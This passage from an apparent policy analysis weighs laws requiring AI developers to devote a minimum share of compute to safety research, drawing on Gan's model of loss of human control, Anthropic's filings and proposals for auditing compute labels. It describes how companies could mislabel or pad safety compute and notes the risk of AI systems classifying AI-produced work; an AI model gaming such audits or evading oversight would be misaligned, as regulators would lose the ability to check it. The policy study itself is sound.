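
None of these rates comes from a calculation of how much safety compute is worth. Jones does calculate how much a society should spend on existential risk, which he treats as the risk that AI kills everyone. His condition for the best share of income, s, is

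s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. He suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. Their product is 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8% of national income.

Jones's fuller model, which makes different assumptions about how well spending works, puts the best amount at 15.8% of GDP in the main case. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Even 1% of American GDP is around $290 billion a year, ten times the research base in the example. Jones makes a strong case for spending more if the risk is anywhere near 1%, but he does not show that the money should buy compute or what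 share one developer should provide.

A high rate can also require more safety compute than a developer's researchers can use well. The developer in the example would need nearly six times its present safety compute to reach 25% of the total. It would be unlikely to hire and train six times as many good safety researchers within a year, so some of the compute would probably go to large, easy experiments of little value. Returns may fall even with enough staff. In Gan's model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, though Gan assumed that relationship rather than measuring it.

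A regulator has to choose the rate before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tested how much that ignorance matters under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work had no spillover into capability, the best fixed shares left the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with fixed shares. With spillover, the gap reached 5.9 points in the main version of the model. An informed regulator would have known that safety work also brought better models sooner, and could have required more of it. On these results, knowing how much safety work speeds up capability research matters more for setting the rate than knowing exactly how productive safety work is.

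### Own compute, donated compute or cash

Developers would mostly prefer to meet the obligation with their own research, because they keep control of it and it involves their own models. The AI Futures Project would let them choose between in-house research and donations. Offering that choice requires an exchange rate between chip-hours, credits and cash, and a badly set rate could make the law largely ineffective.

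Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. If the law counted model credits at list price, a developer with the same margin and spare chips could cover its $1.17 billion shortfall with credits that cost it about $175 million to serve. Counting donations at the cost of the compute that recipients actually use would prevent most of this overvaluation, though the regulator would need the developer's cost records.

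Cash avoids the valuation problem but does not give outsiders access to models. If the law counts only internal work, outsiders get nothing. For example, a law could let developers meet half of the obligation through internal work, require the rest in cash or donated compute, and make model access a separate duty.

### When it falls due

Many taxes are calculated from the previous year's figures, which a company has already closed and audited. With compute growing fourfold a year, doing the same here would leave the levy with little effect. The developer with a research base of $29.2 billion this year would have had about $7.3 billion last year. Ten per cent of that is $730 million, less than half of what it already spends on safety.

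The law could use the current year instead, with quarterly estimates and a correction at the end of the year. Quarterly minimums would also stop developers from leaving everything until December, as OpenAI could have left most of its 2023 pledge until the fourth year.

New obligations need some notice, because developers order compute long before they use it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If a law took effect within three months, developers would have to take chips from existing work or buy short-term capacity at high prices. Eighteen months' notice would let them order more. But if a developer's compute grew fourfold each year, it would be eight times larger by the time the law began.

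Proposals differ on whether the rate should rise or fall after that. The AI Futures Project would start low and raise it, while the best schedules in Gan's model start high and decline. In that model, if a developer facing a 75% chance of catastrophe puts a constant 14.8% of its compute into safety, the chance falls to 57.7%. A schedule that starts above a third and declines in steps reduces it to 51.0% with the same loss to customers. The declining schedule does better because safety knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, and customers lose less from giving up compute while models are weaker.

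That result depends on safety knowledge keeping its full value as models improve. If methods that work on today's models fail on much stronger ones, early compute is less useful. The AI Futures Project also gives a practical reason to start low, which is that nobody has run such a scheme and the first version will probably have loopholes.

### Trading and saving

A law could let developers that exceed the minimum sell their surplus to those that fall short. Suppose two developers each have $10 billion of research compute and face a 10% minimum. One already uses $600 million for safety and the other $1.2 billion. Without trading, the first adds $400 million, and their combined safety compute rises to $2.2 billion. With trading, it can buy the other's $200 million surplus and add only $200 million itself, so the total rises only to $2 billion. The first developer saves money by paying the second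 for work it was already doing.

Trading credits works best for research that everyone can use, since it matters little which company produces it. It works badly for tests and monitoring of a particular model, because a developer that meets part of its obligation by buying credits from a rival may leave its own models without tests they need. A regulator could limit trading to published research. Even then, the market would have only a handful of companies, and a leading developer might refuse to sell to a competitor that badly needed the credits.

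Saving rewards companies that act early, which is useful if Gan is right about timing, but savings held as percentage points grow with a company's research base. If the developer in the worked example reached 12% one year, it could save the extra two percentage points, worth $584 million. If its research base then quadrupled, those two points would excuse it from $2.34 billion of its obligation the next year. Saving a fixed number of dollars or chip-hours would avoid this. Borrowing from future years is riskier, because a developer could release a dangerous model before it did the safety work it owed.

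### The penalty

A developer may choose to pay a fine if it costs less than compliance. Suppose that keeping the missing $1.17 billion of compute in capability research is worth $300 million to the developer. A $200 million fine would not deter it. If the regulator detects only half of all shortfalls, even a $500 million fine is too small, because the expected penalty is $250 million. The regulator could also require the developer to supply the missing compute later, as well as pay the fine.

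A regulator may hesitate to impose a penalty so large that it could ruin a company or close a popular service, and developers will come to expect that hesitation. Very large penalties will also lead developers to describe every borderline project as safety research. But large penalties can make compliance easier to check. The AI Futures Project suggests that if the government is willing to punish violations harshly, whistleblower interviews and protections may be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, although it would still prefer auditors with extensive access.

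### Fixing the amount or the price

A minimum share fixes how much of the base goes to safety but leaves the cost uncertain. The government could instead charge developers for compute they do not use for safety. A developer would then move compute into safety as long as moving each extra dollar's worth cost it less than the charge. The charge therefore limits the cost of complying per dollar of compute, but the government does not know how much safety compute it will get.

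Suppose that moving the first extra dollar into safety costs the developer almost nothing, because the dollar was nearly as useful there anyway. Each further dollar costs it more, and the cost rises by 10 cents for every $1 billion moved in an ordinary year and by 40 cents in a year when chips are scarce. The government can set the 10% minimum from the earlier example or charge 20 cents for each dollar of research compute not used for safety. (The costs and the charge are invented.)

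| | 10% minimum share | Charge of 20 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary year | Moves $1.17 billion; the last dollar costs 12 cents | Moves $2 billion; the last dollar costs 20 cents |
| Chip shortage | Moves $1.17 billion; the last dollar costs 47 cents | Moves $0.5 billion; the last dollar costs 20 cents |

The charge would also collect more than $5 billion a year from this developer. The government could reduce that sum without weakening the incentive by exempting part of the base, as long as the developer still paid the charge on each dollar it might move.

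Costs can change this much in practice. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. These are averages, so they don't show exactly what Anthropic would lose by setting aside one more chip-hour, but that loss has almost certainly grown a great deal.

A charge is better when an extra dollar of safety compute is worth about the same whether the total is a little high or a little low. This is mostly true of long-term research, because its results accumulate over years and a developer can do less during a shortage and more afterwards. A fixed amount is better when falling short could be disastrous. For example, tests for a dangerous ability must find it before release, because more compute next year does not help if the model is already on the market.

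Differences of opinion about risk are another reason to set a minimum. Gan cites a 2023 paper by Guerreiro and colleagues which shows that taxes are inadequate when developers disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks its models are harmless sees little value in safety work, so it will pay the tax and carry on, even though its safety work may matter most to everyone else.

A minimum share does not fix the number of chip-hours, because the base can grow or shrink. If the regulator needs a fixed amount of testing for each model, it should require that amount directly. For general research, it could combine a minimum share with a buyout price. At a buyout price of 30 cents, the developer in the example would still move the full $1.17 billion in an ordinary year. In a shortage, it would move $750 million and pay about $125 million to buy out the rest.

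## Who gives up the compute

A developer whose chips are all in use can free up compute for more safety work by serving its customers less or doing less capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, prompted partly by the AI Futures Project's proposal for minimum shares, compares these two options in a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible but will accept only a limited loss to customers and a limited delay to progress.

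### How the model works

One developer divides its compute three ways:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute for capability research, s is the share for safety research, and i is the share for serving customers. The total stock of compute, K, doubles every six months, so even a constant share is a growing amount.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at a pace of

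φ(F) · (x·K)^ε

φ(F) is the productivity of research at each level of capability. It rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute, and Gan sets it at one half. If the developer halves its research share, the pace at any given date and level of capability falls to about 71% of what it was, and the developer finishes in month 22 instead of month 18. Without growth in K, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens it to about four months because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels.

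Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Each month adds

σ · [½ + ½·√(s/s₀)]

where s₀ is the starting safety share of 5% and σ, about 0.086, is what a month adds at that share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something just by studying the models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so four times the safety share only doubles it.

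The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, the hazard, is

(h + k·pace) · e^(−S)

Both h and k depend on the level of capability, where h is the danger of spending another month with models at that level and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slower research adds months of exposure to h but leaves the total danger from k unchanged. Each extra 0.69 of safety knowledge, S, halves both. At the starting shares, 18 months of learning reduces the hazard to about a fifth of what it would be with no safety knowledge.

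Gan values customer services by the square root of the compute serving customers, adjusted for model quality, so each chip taken from customers reduces that value by more than the one before. The regulator caps the total services customers lose over the transition. In the main comparisons, the cap is 11.5% of what they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. The regulator also requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late. This deadline stands in for a rival that would overtake a slower developer.

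### What customers' compute buys

The model starts with 50% of compute going to research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and with a 75% probability of catastrophe, taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan interpreted another of the group's judgments to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower this probability to 40%, and chose σ to match.

If customers give up all the compute their budget allows, their share falls from 45% to 35.2%. They lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of the value of their services. Safety's share almost triples, to 14.8%, and knowledge accumulates about 36% faster. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57.7%.

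The table compares this rule with others that cost customers the same.

| Rule | Research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting shares | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, one change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | 50% | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
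| Research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The last rule delays completion by about 1.2 months. It meets the service budget only if customers could not use the compute freed when the takeoff period ends.

Changing the shares once achieves most of what the twelve-stage schedule does. The change comes when F reaches 0.3. Research is slow at first, so by the formula for the reference dates this happens at about month 12 of 18. The developer therefore spends a quarter of its compute on safety for the first year. Customers can bear this because more than half of the period's services, by value, come in the last six months, when there are more chips and the models are better. In the twelve-stage schedule, safety's share reaches its 5% floor at around month 15.

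The case for spending early depends on assumptions about customers and safety research. Gan gives a unit of services the same weight at every date, but a society that is richer later might miss a lost unit less. Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. If safety research gained from a growing stock of chips as customers do, one reason to spend early would disappear. Waiting could also be better if safety research became much more productive as models improved, though in the model its productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the period.

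### Customers or research

Taking a percentage point of compute from customers gives them less service until the takeoff period ends, but it does not delay any new level of capability.

Taking the point from research leaves customers' share unchanged but delays completion by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety researchers have a little more time before the developer reaches each dangerous level, but the developer also spends longer at each level. In the baseline, the extra time beforehand matters more, so taking a point from research reduces the hazard 25% more than taking one from customers.

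The delay also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period. Gan considers two extreme cases. In one, all the freed compute can serve customers immediately, and their share jumps to 95%. In the other, customers cannot use any of it, perhaps because the developer built those machines for training, and their share stays at 45%. The comparison below sets the effects of taking one percentage point of compute from customers at 1.

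| Source of one extra point of safety compute | Hazard it removes | Services customers lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 1 | 1 |
| Research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 1.25 | 1.68 |
| Research, if customers later get 63.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Research, if customers stay at 45% | 1.25 | 0.94 |

The third row gives the threshold, 63.5%. If customers will get more than that share of compute after the takeoff period, they lose more from a delay than from giving up the safety compute now. If they will get less, taking the safety compute from capability research causes a smaller loss.

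A larger service budget raises the threshold because the more compute customers have given up, the more they miss the next point. When their share has dropped from 35.2% to 22%, losing another point harms them about a quarter more than it did at 35.2%. Taking a point from research harms them less than a tenth more than before, even if they could later use every freed chip, and its advantage in reducing the hazard has grown. Customers' share reaches 22% at a budget of about 30% of takeoff-period services. Above that budget, research is the better source of compute even if customers could use every freed chip.

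Taking compute from research as well as from customers helps only a little at smaller budgets. At a budget of 34.5%, the best twelve-stage rule that cuts both leaves the probability of catastrophe about two percentage points lower than the best rule that cuts only customer compute. At 69.1%, the difference is almost nine points. The cuts to research come mostly at the beginning, when an extra month with the current models is still fairly safe and every later level benefits from the time gained.

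### What reverses the answer

The threshold depends heavily on three assumptions. With the service budget set at 11.5%, the table gives values at which one source is cheaper regardless of how much compute customers can use later.

| Assumption | Baseline | Research is cheaper | Customers are cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research's share of compute at the start | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
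| Response of research to compute (ε) | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Exponent on customers' use (η) | 0.5 | 0.25, for example | 0.75, for example |

In the first row, a developer that already puts most of its compute into research loses less time by giving up one percentage point, because one point is a smaller share of 65 than of 35.

The second row covers how strongly research depends on chips. If a developer halves its research compute, the pace falls by about 19% when ε is 0.31 and by about 45% when it is 0.85. At 0.31, research depends mostly on ideas and staff, so the developer can spare the chips.

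The exponent η measures how quickly the value of additional use falls for customers. In the baseline, η is 0.5, so value grows with the square root of use. A lower η means that customers value their first uses highly and later ones much less, so the loss grows quickly as more compute is taken from them. Gan links η to prices: if developers charge what the last unit of use is worth, a 1% price rise reduces use by 1/(1 − η) per cent, or 2% in the baseline. But 2025 estimates by Demirer and colleagues, which Gan cites, put the short-run reduction at just above 1%. η would then be close to zero, and taking compute from research would lose far less value than taking it from customers. Businesses may respond more strongly to prices once they have had time to change their software, which would raise η. Even so, the baseline seems to understate the loss from taking compute from customers.

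The best source of compute also depends on how productive safety research is. If it were a tenth as productive as in the baseline, slowing capabilities research would mainly prolong the dangerous period, and taking compute from customers would be the better choice in both extreme cases. If nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, extra chips would add little knowledge but extra time would still help, so the compute should come from capabilities research.

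The starting probability of 75% does not affect who should give up compute. When Gan reruns the model with 25% instead, the threshold stays at 63.5%, and the twelve-stage schedule lowers the probability to 13.8%. The threshold also stays between about 60% and 64% for takeoff periods from 9 to 36 months.

### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence on the first row of the table. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Because that share is above 64%, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

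Gan adds that Anthropic has been turning away demand. A company that keeps chips for research when it could use them to sell more access to its models presumably values the research more. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits the company more than society, and the company may not count the full risk of a catastrophe. A regulator who counted that full risk would therefore want less capability research than Anthropic does.

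But the 73% includes free users, who should count as customers in the model. Taking them out lowers the share to about 66%, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. If 6% of that was safety work, as in the one week for which Anthropic has published a figure, about 62% remains. That is below 64%, and it would be lower still without the office work Anthropic's own staff did with Claude. But the 66% is a lower limit, so the true research share could be higher, and it is unclear from the accounts whether it is above or below 64%.

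A company can also easily cross the threshold from one year to the next. The same calculation for 2025 puts at least 62% of compute spending outside serving paying customers, just under the threshold, so a rule based on these accounts would have required Anthropic to take compute from customers one year and from research the next. The figures are also in dollars, and chip-hours may be divided differently.

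If the true share lies between 42% and 64%, the answer depends on whether customers could use the freed compute. Anthropic has been turning away demand, which suggests that they could. However, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter and raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Anthropic also warned that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it, according to Tom's Hardware. If chips were standing idle, safety compute would take very little away from customers.

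If a rule sets only a minimum share of compute for safety, the developer can choose where that compute comes from, and it might well take it from customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this will give up research compute last. A separate minimum for customers, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes, would force it to give up research compute.

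### Assumptions behind the numbers

The model's probabilities depend on judgments that nobody has been able to test. If the 12-month pause lowered the risk to 50% rather than 40%, the twelve-stage schedule would leave it at 58.1% rather than 51.0%. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for instance because very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger instead continued at its full final rate, falling only as knowledge grew, the probability of catastrophe would be almost 100% with the starting shares and above 99% with a constant safety share of about 14.5%. But the threshold would hardly change, so the model is more useful for comparing sources than for predicting how much safety either one provides.

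Gan models a regulator and a single developer, which has no aims of its own and follows the regulator's rules. The regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and tell safety research from capability research. A rule's burden changes if safety work also makes models more capable. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the result.

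Gan's model contains no prices. Customers lose "services", but Gan cannot say whether they would pay more, wait longer or accept a weaker AI model, or how much of the loss would fall on the developer's shareholders. The total stock of compute also grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does, so the developer cannot respond in the most obvious way, by changing how fast it adds compute.

### Investment, prices and smaller rivals

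A developer that needs compute for safety can try to buy more, but long contracts make it reasonable to assume that its compute growth is fixed for a few years. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and it must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity.

But capacity can also grow at short notice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's short-term purchases in the third quarter of 2026 turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Capacity can shrink too, since either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027.

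The developer in the earlier example spends $40 billion a year on compute and falls $1.17 billion short of the 10% minimum. If it met the rule with new chips or with chips taken from customers, it would need about $1.3 billion, because the base for the 10% would grow too. Anthropic earned $6.84 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that average, taking $1.3 billion of compute from customers could cost the developer almost $9 billion in revenue. Buying the same compute would cost $2.6 billion even at twice the usual price.

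The loss of revenue would be smaller, because the developer would drop its least profitable uses first. But the gap is still wide enough that a developer with cash would probably buy chips before turning away customers. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so its investors could cover such a bill for years.

If every frontier developer did this during a shortage, they would bid chips away from other users. Those users have most of the world's AI compute, so there is plenty to bid for. The compute for safety might then come from a hospital, a university or a small AI company that could no longer afford it, with little loss to frontier customers or capability research. The model doesn't include this outcome, which could be the most likely one for a small mandate.

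If developers did serve customers less, they could recover lost revenue by raising prices. If a 1% price rise reduces use by only about 1%, selling fewer tokens at a higher price brings in nearly the same revenue, and customers bear most of the cost. This works if the rule binds all developers, because a company that raised its prices alone would lose customers to its rivals.

A mandate could also reduce future investment. By Understanding AI's calculations, Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the compute it has ordered, and growth is already slowing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A company that expected to keep less of its revenue would probably order fewer chips. India's spending law provides some evidence that investors notice such rules, since affected companies lost about 3%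 of their value when the government announced the plan. But that law was based on profits, and the fall in share prices is weak evidence of how much the companies went on to invest. In Gan's model, slower growth in compute would slow capability research, so a regulator might not regard all of the lost investment as harmful.

Smaller rivals could gain or lose. A young developer with few customers would have to take most of its safety compute from research. In Gan's formula, this slows research less when research starts with a larger share of compute. Cutting that share from 90% to 80% reduces the pace by about 6%, while cutting it from 50% to 40% reduces it by 11%. Money is likely to be the bigger problem, because a small company without long-term contracts buys more of its compute at short-term prices and doesn't have $131.7 billion to draw on.

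Anthropic's largest rivals are better protected from the cost of a mandate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. If a mandate raised chip prices, Google would recover some of its own safety spending from Anthropic and the other customers that rent its compute.

Exempting small companies would remove their burden but give them time to catch up. At an 11.5% service budget they would gain little time, because the constant rule that takes compute from research delays the developer by little more than a month, compared with the year that Gan's deadline allows. Anthropic might object even to that short delay, because on thezvi's reading of the prospectus it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

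## Deciding what counts as safety compute and checking it

How much a minimum safety share requires of a developer depends on how safety work is defined. Suppose a developer runs three jobs. The first is an interpretability study, which examines what happens inside a model. Researchers record activations to see whether the model represents a statement as false while asserting it. The second is a training run that teaches a model to follow instructions more exactly. The third is monitoring, in which a smaller model reads customers' conversations with a chatbot and blocks requests for help with weapons. Each job could arguably be given any of three labels.

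| Job | As safety work | As capability research | As ordinary operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability study | It may help people catch a model that lies | The findings may show how to train a better model | The developer may be tracing the cause of a customer's complaint |
| Instruction training | The model becomes less likely to act against people's wishes | The model completes more tasks | Customers expect it in every new version |
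| Monitoring | It stops some misuse | The developer may train its next model on the flagged conversations | It grows with sales, like any other cost of running the chatbot |

Suppose the developer uses 1,000 units of compute that week, including 10 for the study, 60 for the training and 40 for the monitoring. If all three count as safety compute, safety's share is 11%. If only the study counts, it is 1%. Depending on the definition, the same work would either meet a 5% minimum more than twice over or reach only a fifth of it.

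### Anthropic's count

Anthropic published a count of its own research compute in September 2026. The sample covered the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). About 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Of the R&D compute that AI agents directed, about 12% went to safety. Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic classed work as capability when it advanced safety and capability equally, which is why Anthropic calls the figures conservative.

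Under those rules, the interpretability study would probably count as safety. The instruction training would count as capability if its two benefits were equal. The monitoring might not appear, because running a product is not R&D.

Tom's Hardware broadly estimated that R&D took about 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year. On that estimate, 6% of R&D compute for safety would be about 4% of the company's total compute. Anthropic could therefore fall short of the AI Futures Project's suggested starting minimum, which is 5% of all compute, even though its 6% figure appears to meet it.

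The 12% figure has yet another base, the R&D compute that agents directed. If agents directed a fifth of all R&D compute, they would account for 2.4 of the 6 percentage points that went to safety, and safety would get 4.5% of the compute that people directed. One possible reason for such a gap is that people still launch the largest training runs, which would add a lot of capability compute to their total.

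A single week is also a small sample. A developer might normally use 1,000 units of research compute a week, 60 of them for safety. If it adds a 500-unit training run one week, safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, although the safety teams still use 60 units.

Anthropic's share-sale filing helps explain why the company needed a special measurement. Anthropic plans its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to a passage that Gan quotes. The same chip can run a safety experiment in the morning and answer customers in the afternoon, so an inspector who visited the data centre would find no separate safety machines to count. To measure the safety share, someone has to decide which jobs count as safety work and add up the compute they use.

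### Rules for mixed work

Work that improves both safety and capability is the hardest to label. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish compute accounts that count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. Under this rule, the instruction training would clearly count as capability research, and the interpretability study might too.

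In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain the reasoning behind such strictness. They would rather classify a harmless job as capability research than leave real capability research unlabeled. They also want a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition would treat everything an AI company does as capability work, but then a company that had to cut back would have no room to move compute into safety. They are willing to ignore small jobs, which hardly affect the total.

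Both proposals are meant for limits on capability research, where wrongly labeling a project "capability" does little harm. The same mistake does more harm under a minimum safety share. Research on models that write out their reasoning, for example, would earn no credit under the strict rule, because the method also improves performance. A developer would have a reason to choose projects that could not improve its models, even if other projects would do more for safety. A regulator could give half credit for mixed work, which would make each classification matter less. But it would then have to estimate how much the work improved capabilities, which is harder than noticing that it did.

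Monitoring needs a separate line in the accounts. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure as an illustration:

| Use | Share of all compute |
| --- | --- |
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that the developer also trains on | 2% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The safety share is at most 4% without the classifiers and up to 8% with them. If developers report classifier compute separately, a legislator can include it or leave it out without asking for new data.

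### Checking a developer's figures

Dean and Larsen's procedure begins with a log of all the compute a company uses. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company also records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. Recording the agent matters because a manager who approves a safety project may not know every job that agents later launch under its name. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once in August.

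The company then uses AI to label the jobs, and people review some of the labels. No standard method exists for this. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate work that AI produced. A classifier can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so reviewers should look for patterns in its errors as well as count them.

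An outside reviewer cannot read every project but can check a sample. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company describe perhaps 30 projects from its non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of that compute really went to capability research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If 2% did, the chance would be only 45%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every mislabelled project. A reviewer who recognises only half of them would still find at least one in the 10% case about 79% of the time.

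Random sampling cannot find a job that was never logged, so the auditor must also compare the log with the company's total capacity. A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents provides 16.8 million chip-hours a week. Suppose the developer must use 5% of its chip-hours for safety but uses only 750,000, or 4.5%. If it left 1.8 million chip-hours of capability research out of the log, the recorded total would fall to 15 million and safety's share would appear to be exactly 5%. An auditor who knew the size of the fleet would see that 1.8 million chip-hours were missing.

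The developer might say the missing hours were idle. Some would be, since every fleet includes spare machines, broken ones and new racks not yet switched on. Electricity records could help test the claim, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones.

People can count chips with fairly simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips could also report their location remotely. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and its allocation as verifiable now or in the near future. This is more convincing for the amount than for the allocation, because a camera cannot distinguish a safety experiment from a capability experiment on the same rack.

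Dean and Larsen envisage a report every two weeks that includes an estimate of its error rate and is verified by a third-party auditor. Frequent reports would solve the problem of unrepresentative weeks. Companies could begin by including the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, but Dean and Larsen want them to move soon to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. That would give chief executives who could be held liable good reason to check the numbers first. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could also help, since the company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that they will monitor metrics such as these.

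Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any particular detail. They think the basic procedure would be too weak to verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to evade it, and that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's whole safety allocation. An audit with that error could show that capability research had fallen from 64% of compute to 20%, but it could not reliably distinguish a developer that uses 4% of its compute for safety from one that meets a 5% minimum.

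### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers could check part of what a developer reports about its compute use, because they already keep billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these data can show how much compute a job used and probably what type of job it was, such as a large training run or inference. A provider cannot currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

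In the opening example, a provider might therefore recognise the instruction training as training and the monitoring as inference, but it could not tell whether the interpretability researchers were trying to detect lies or make the model faster. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which protects data while a machine processes it, will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing their secrets, but it needs more research.

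Cloud records are more useful for checking the total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so an auditor could add up the suppliers' bills and compare the sum with the developer's log. The auditor would need bills from every supplier, including those that sold capacity for only a few weeks. This check is weaker for Google, which supplies its own chips. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover internal supply, so that a company cannot avoid it by not listing itself as a customer. Even then, Google would be confirming its own figures, so an outsider would have to inspect the meters.

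### Principles from compute thresholds

Regulators already face a related accounting problem. Some laws apply only above a certain amount of compute or development cost, such as 10²⁶ operations in Illinois, so companies have a reason to report low totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting compute and cost. They are meant to make the totals harder to game without discouraging companies from reducing risks, and to be applied consistently across companies and jurisdictions.

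One of the principles proposed by Casper and colleagues is that compute used only for safety should not count toward a regulatory threshold. Without this exemption, a company might cross a threshold because it had tested its model more thoroughly. A law requiring developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety could apply the same test to decide what counts toward that share. Instruction training would not count, because it does not serve only safety. Casper and colleagues also warn about "safetywashing", in which a company passes off capability work as safety work.

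Developers are probably more tempted to mislabel capability work as safety work under a minimum share than under a compute threshold. A false label helps a company avoid a threshold only if the job is large enough to bring the company's total below it. Under a minimum share, every mislabeled chip-hour is one more that the developer can keep for capability research. If both kinds of law applied, a false label would lower the developer's total for the threshold and also raise its safety share.

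A safety compute requirement could discourage monitoring if monitoring counts towards a developer's total compute but not towards its safety work. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute and must devote 5% of the total, or 50 units, to safety work. If it adds 100 units of monitoring, the requirement rises to 55 units. Leaving monitoring out of both the total and the safety work would avoid this. Legislators who want more monitoring could require it separately.

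Casper and colleagues also call for itemised, auditable reports. For a minimum share of safety compute, such a report could list each large safety project with its purpose, chip type, hours and results. An auditor could then check a sample of the projects, which the 6% figure alone would not allow.

### Ways to game the count

A developer can often relabel a project without lying. Its researchers may have several honest reasons for an experiment, and after the law passes they will list the safety reason first. Dean and Larsen recognise this, and want companies to state in their reports that they have not misclassified projects, so that executives have to ask whether it has happened. The AI Futures Project's publication condition would also make relabelling less rewarding.

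Low-value jobs are harder to object to because they can be genuine safety work. A developer short of its target in the last week of a quarter could run the same easy test a million times. It would need few staff, and if it used chips that would otherwise be idle, it would give up almost nothing. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle, and using a third of that for repeated tests would add more than two percentage points to the developer's safety share. The log would be accurate and every label correct. To prevent this kind of padding, a regulator would have to refuse credit for more runs than the test needs statistically, or ask outside researchers whether a sample of projects was worth doing.

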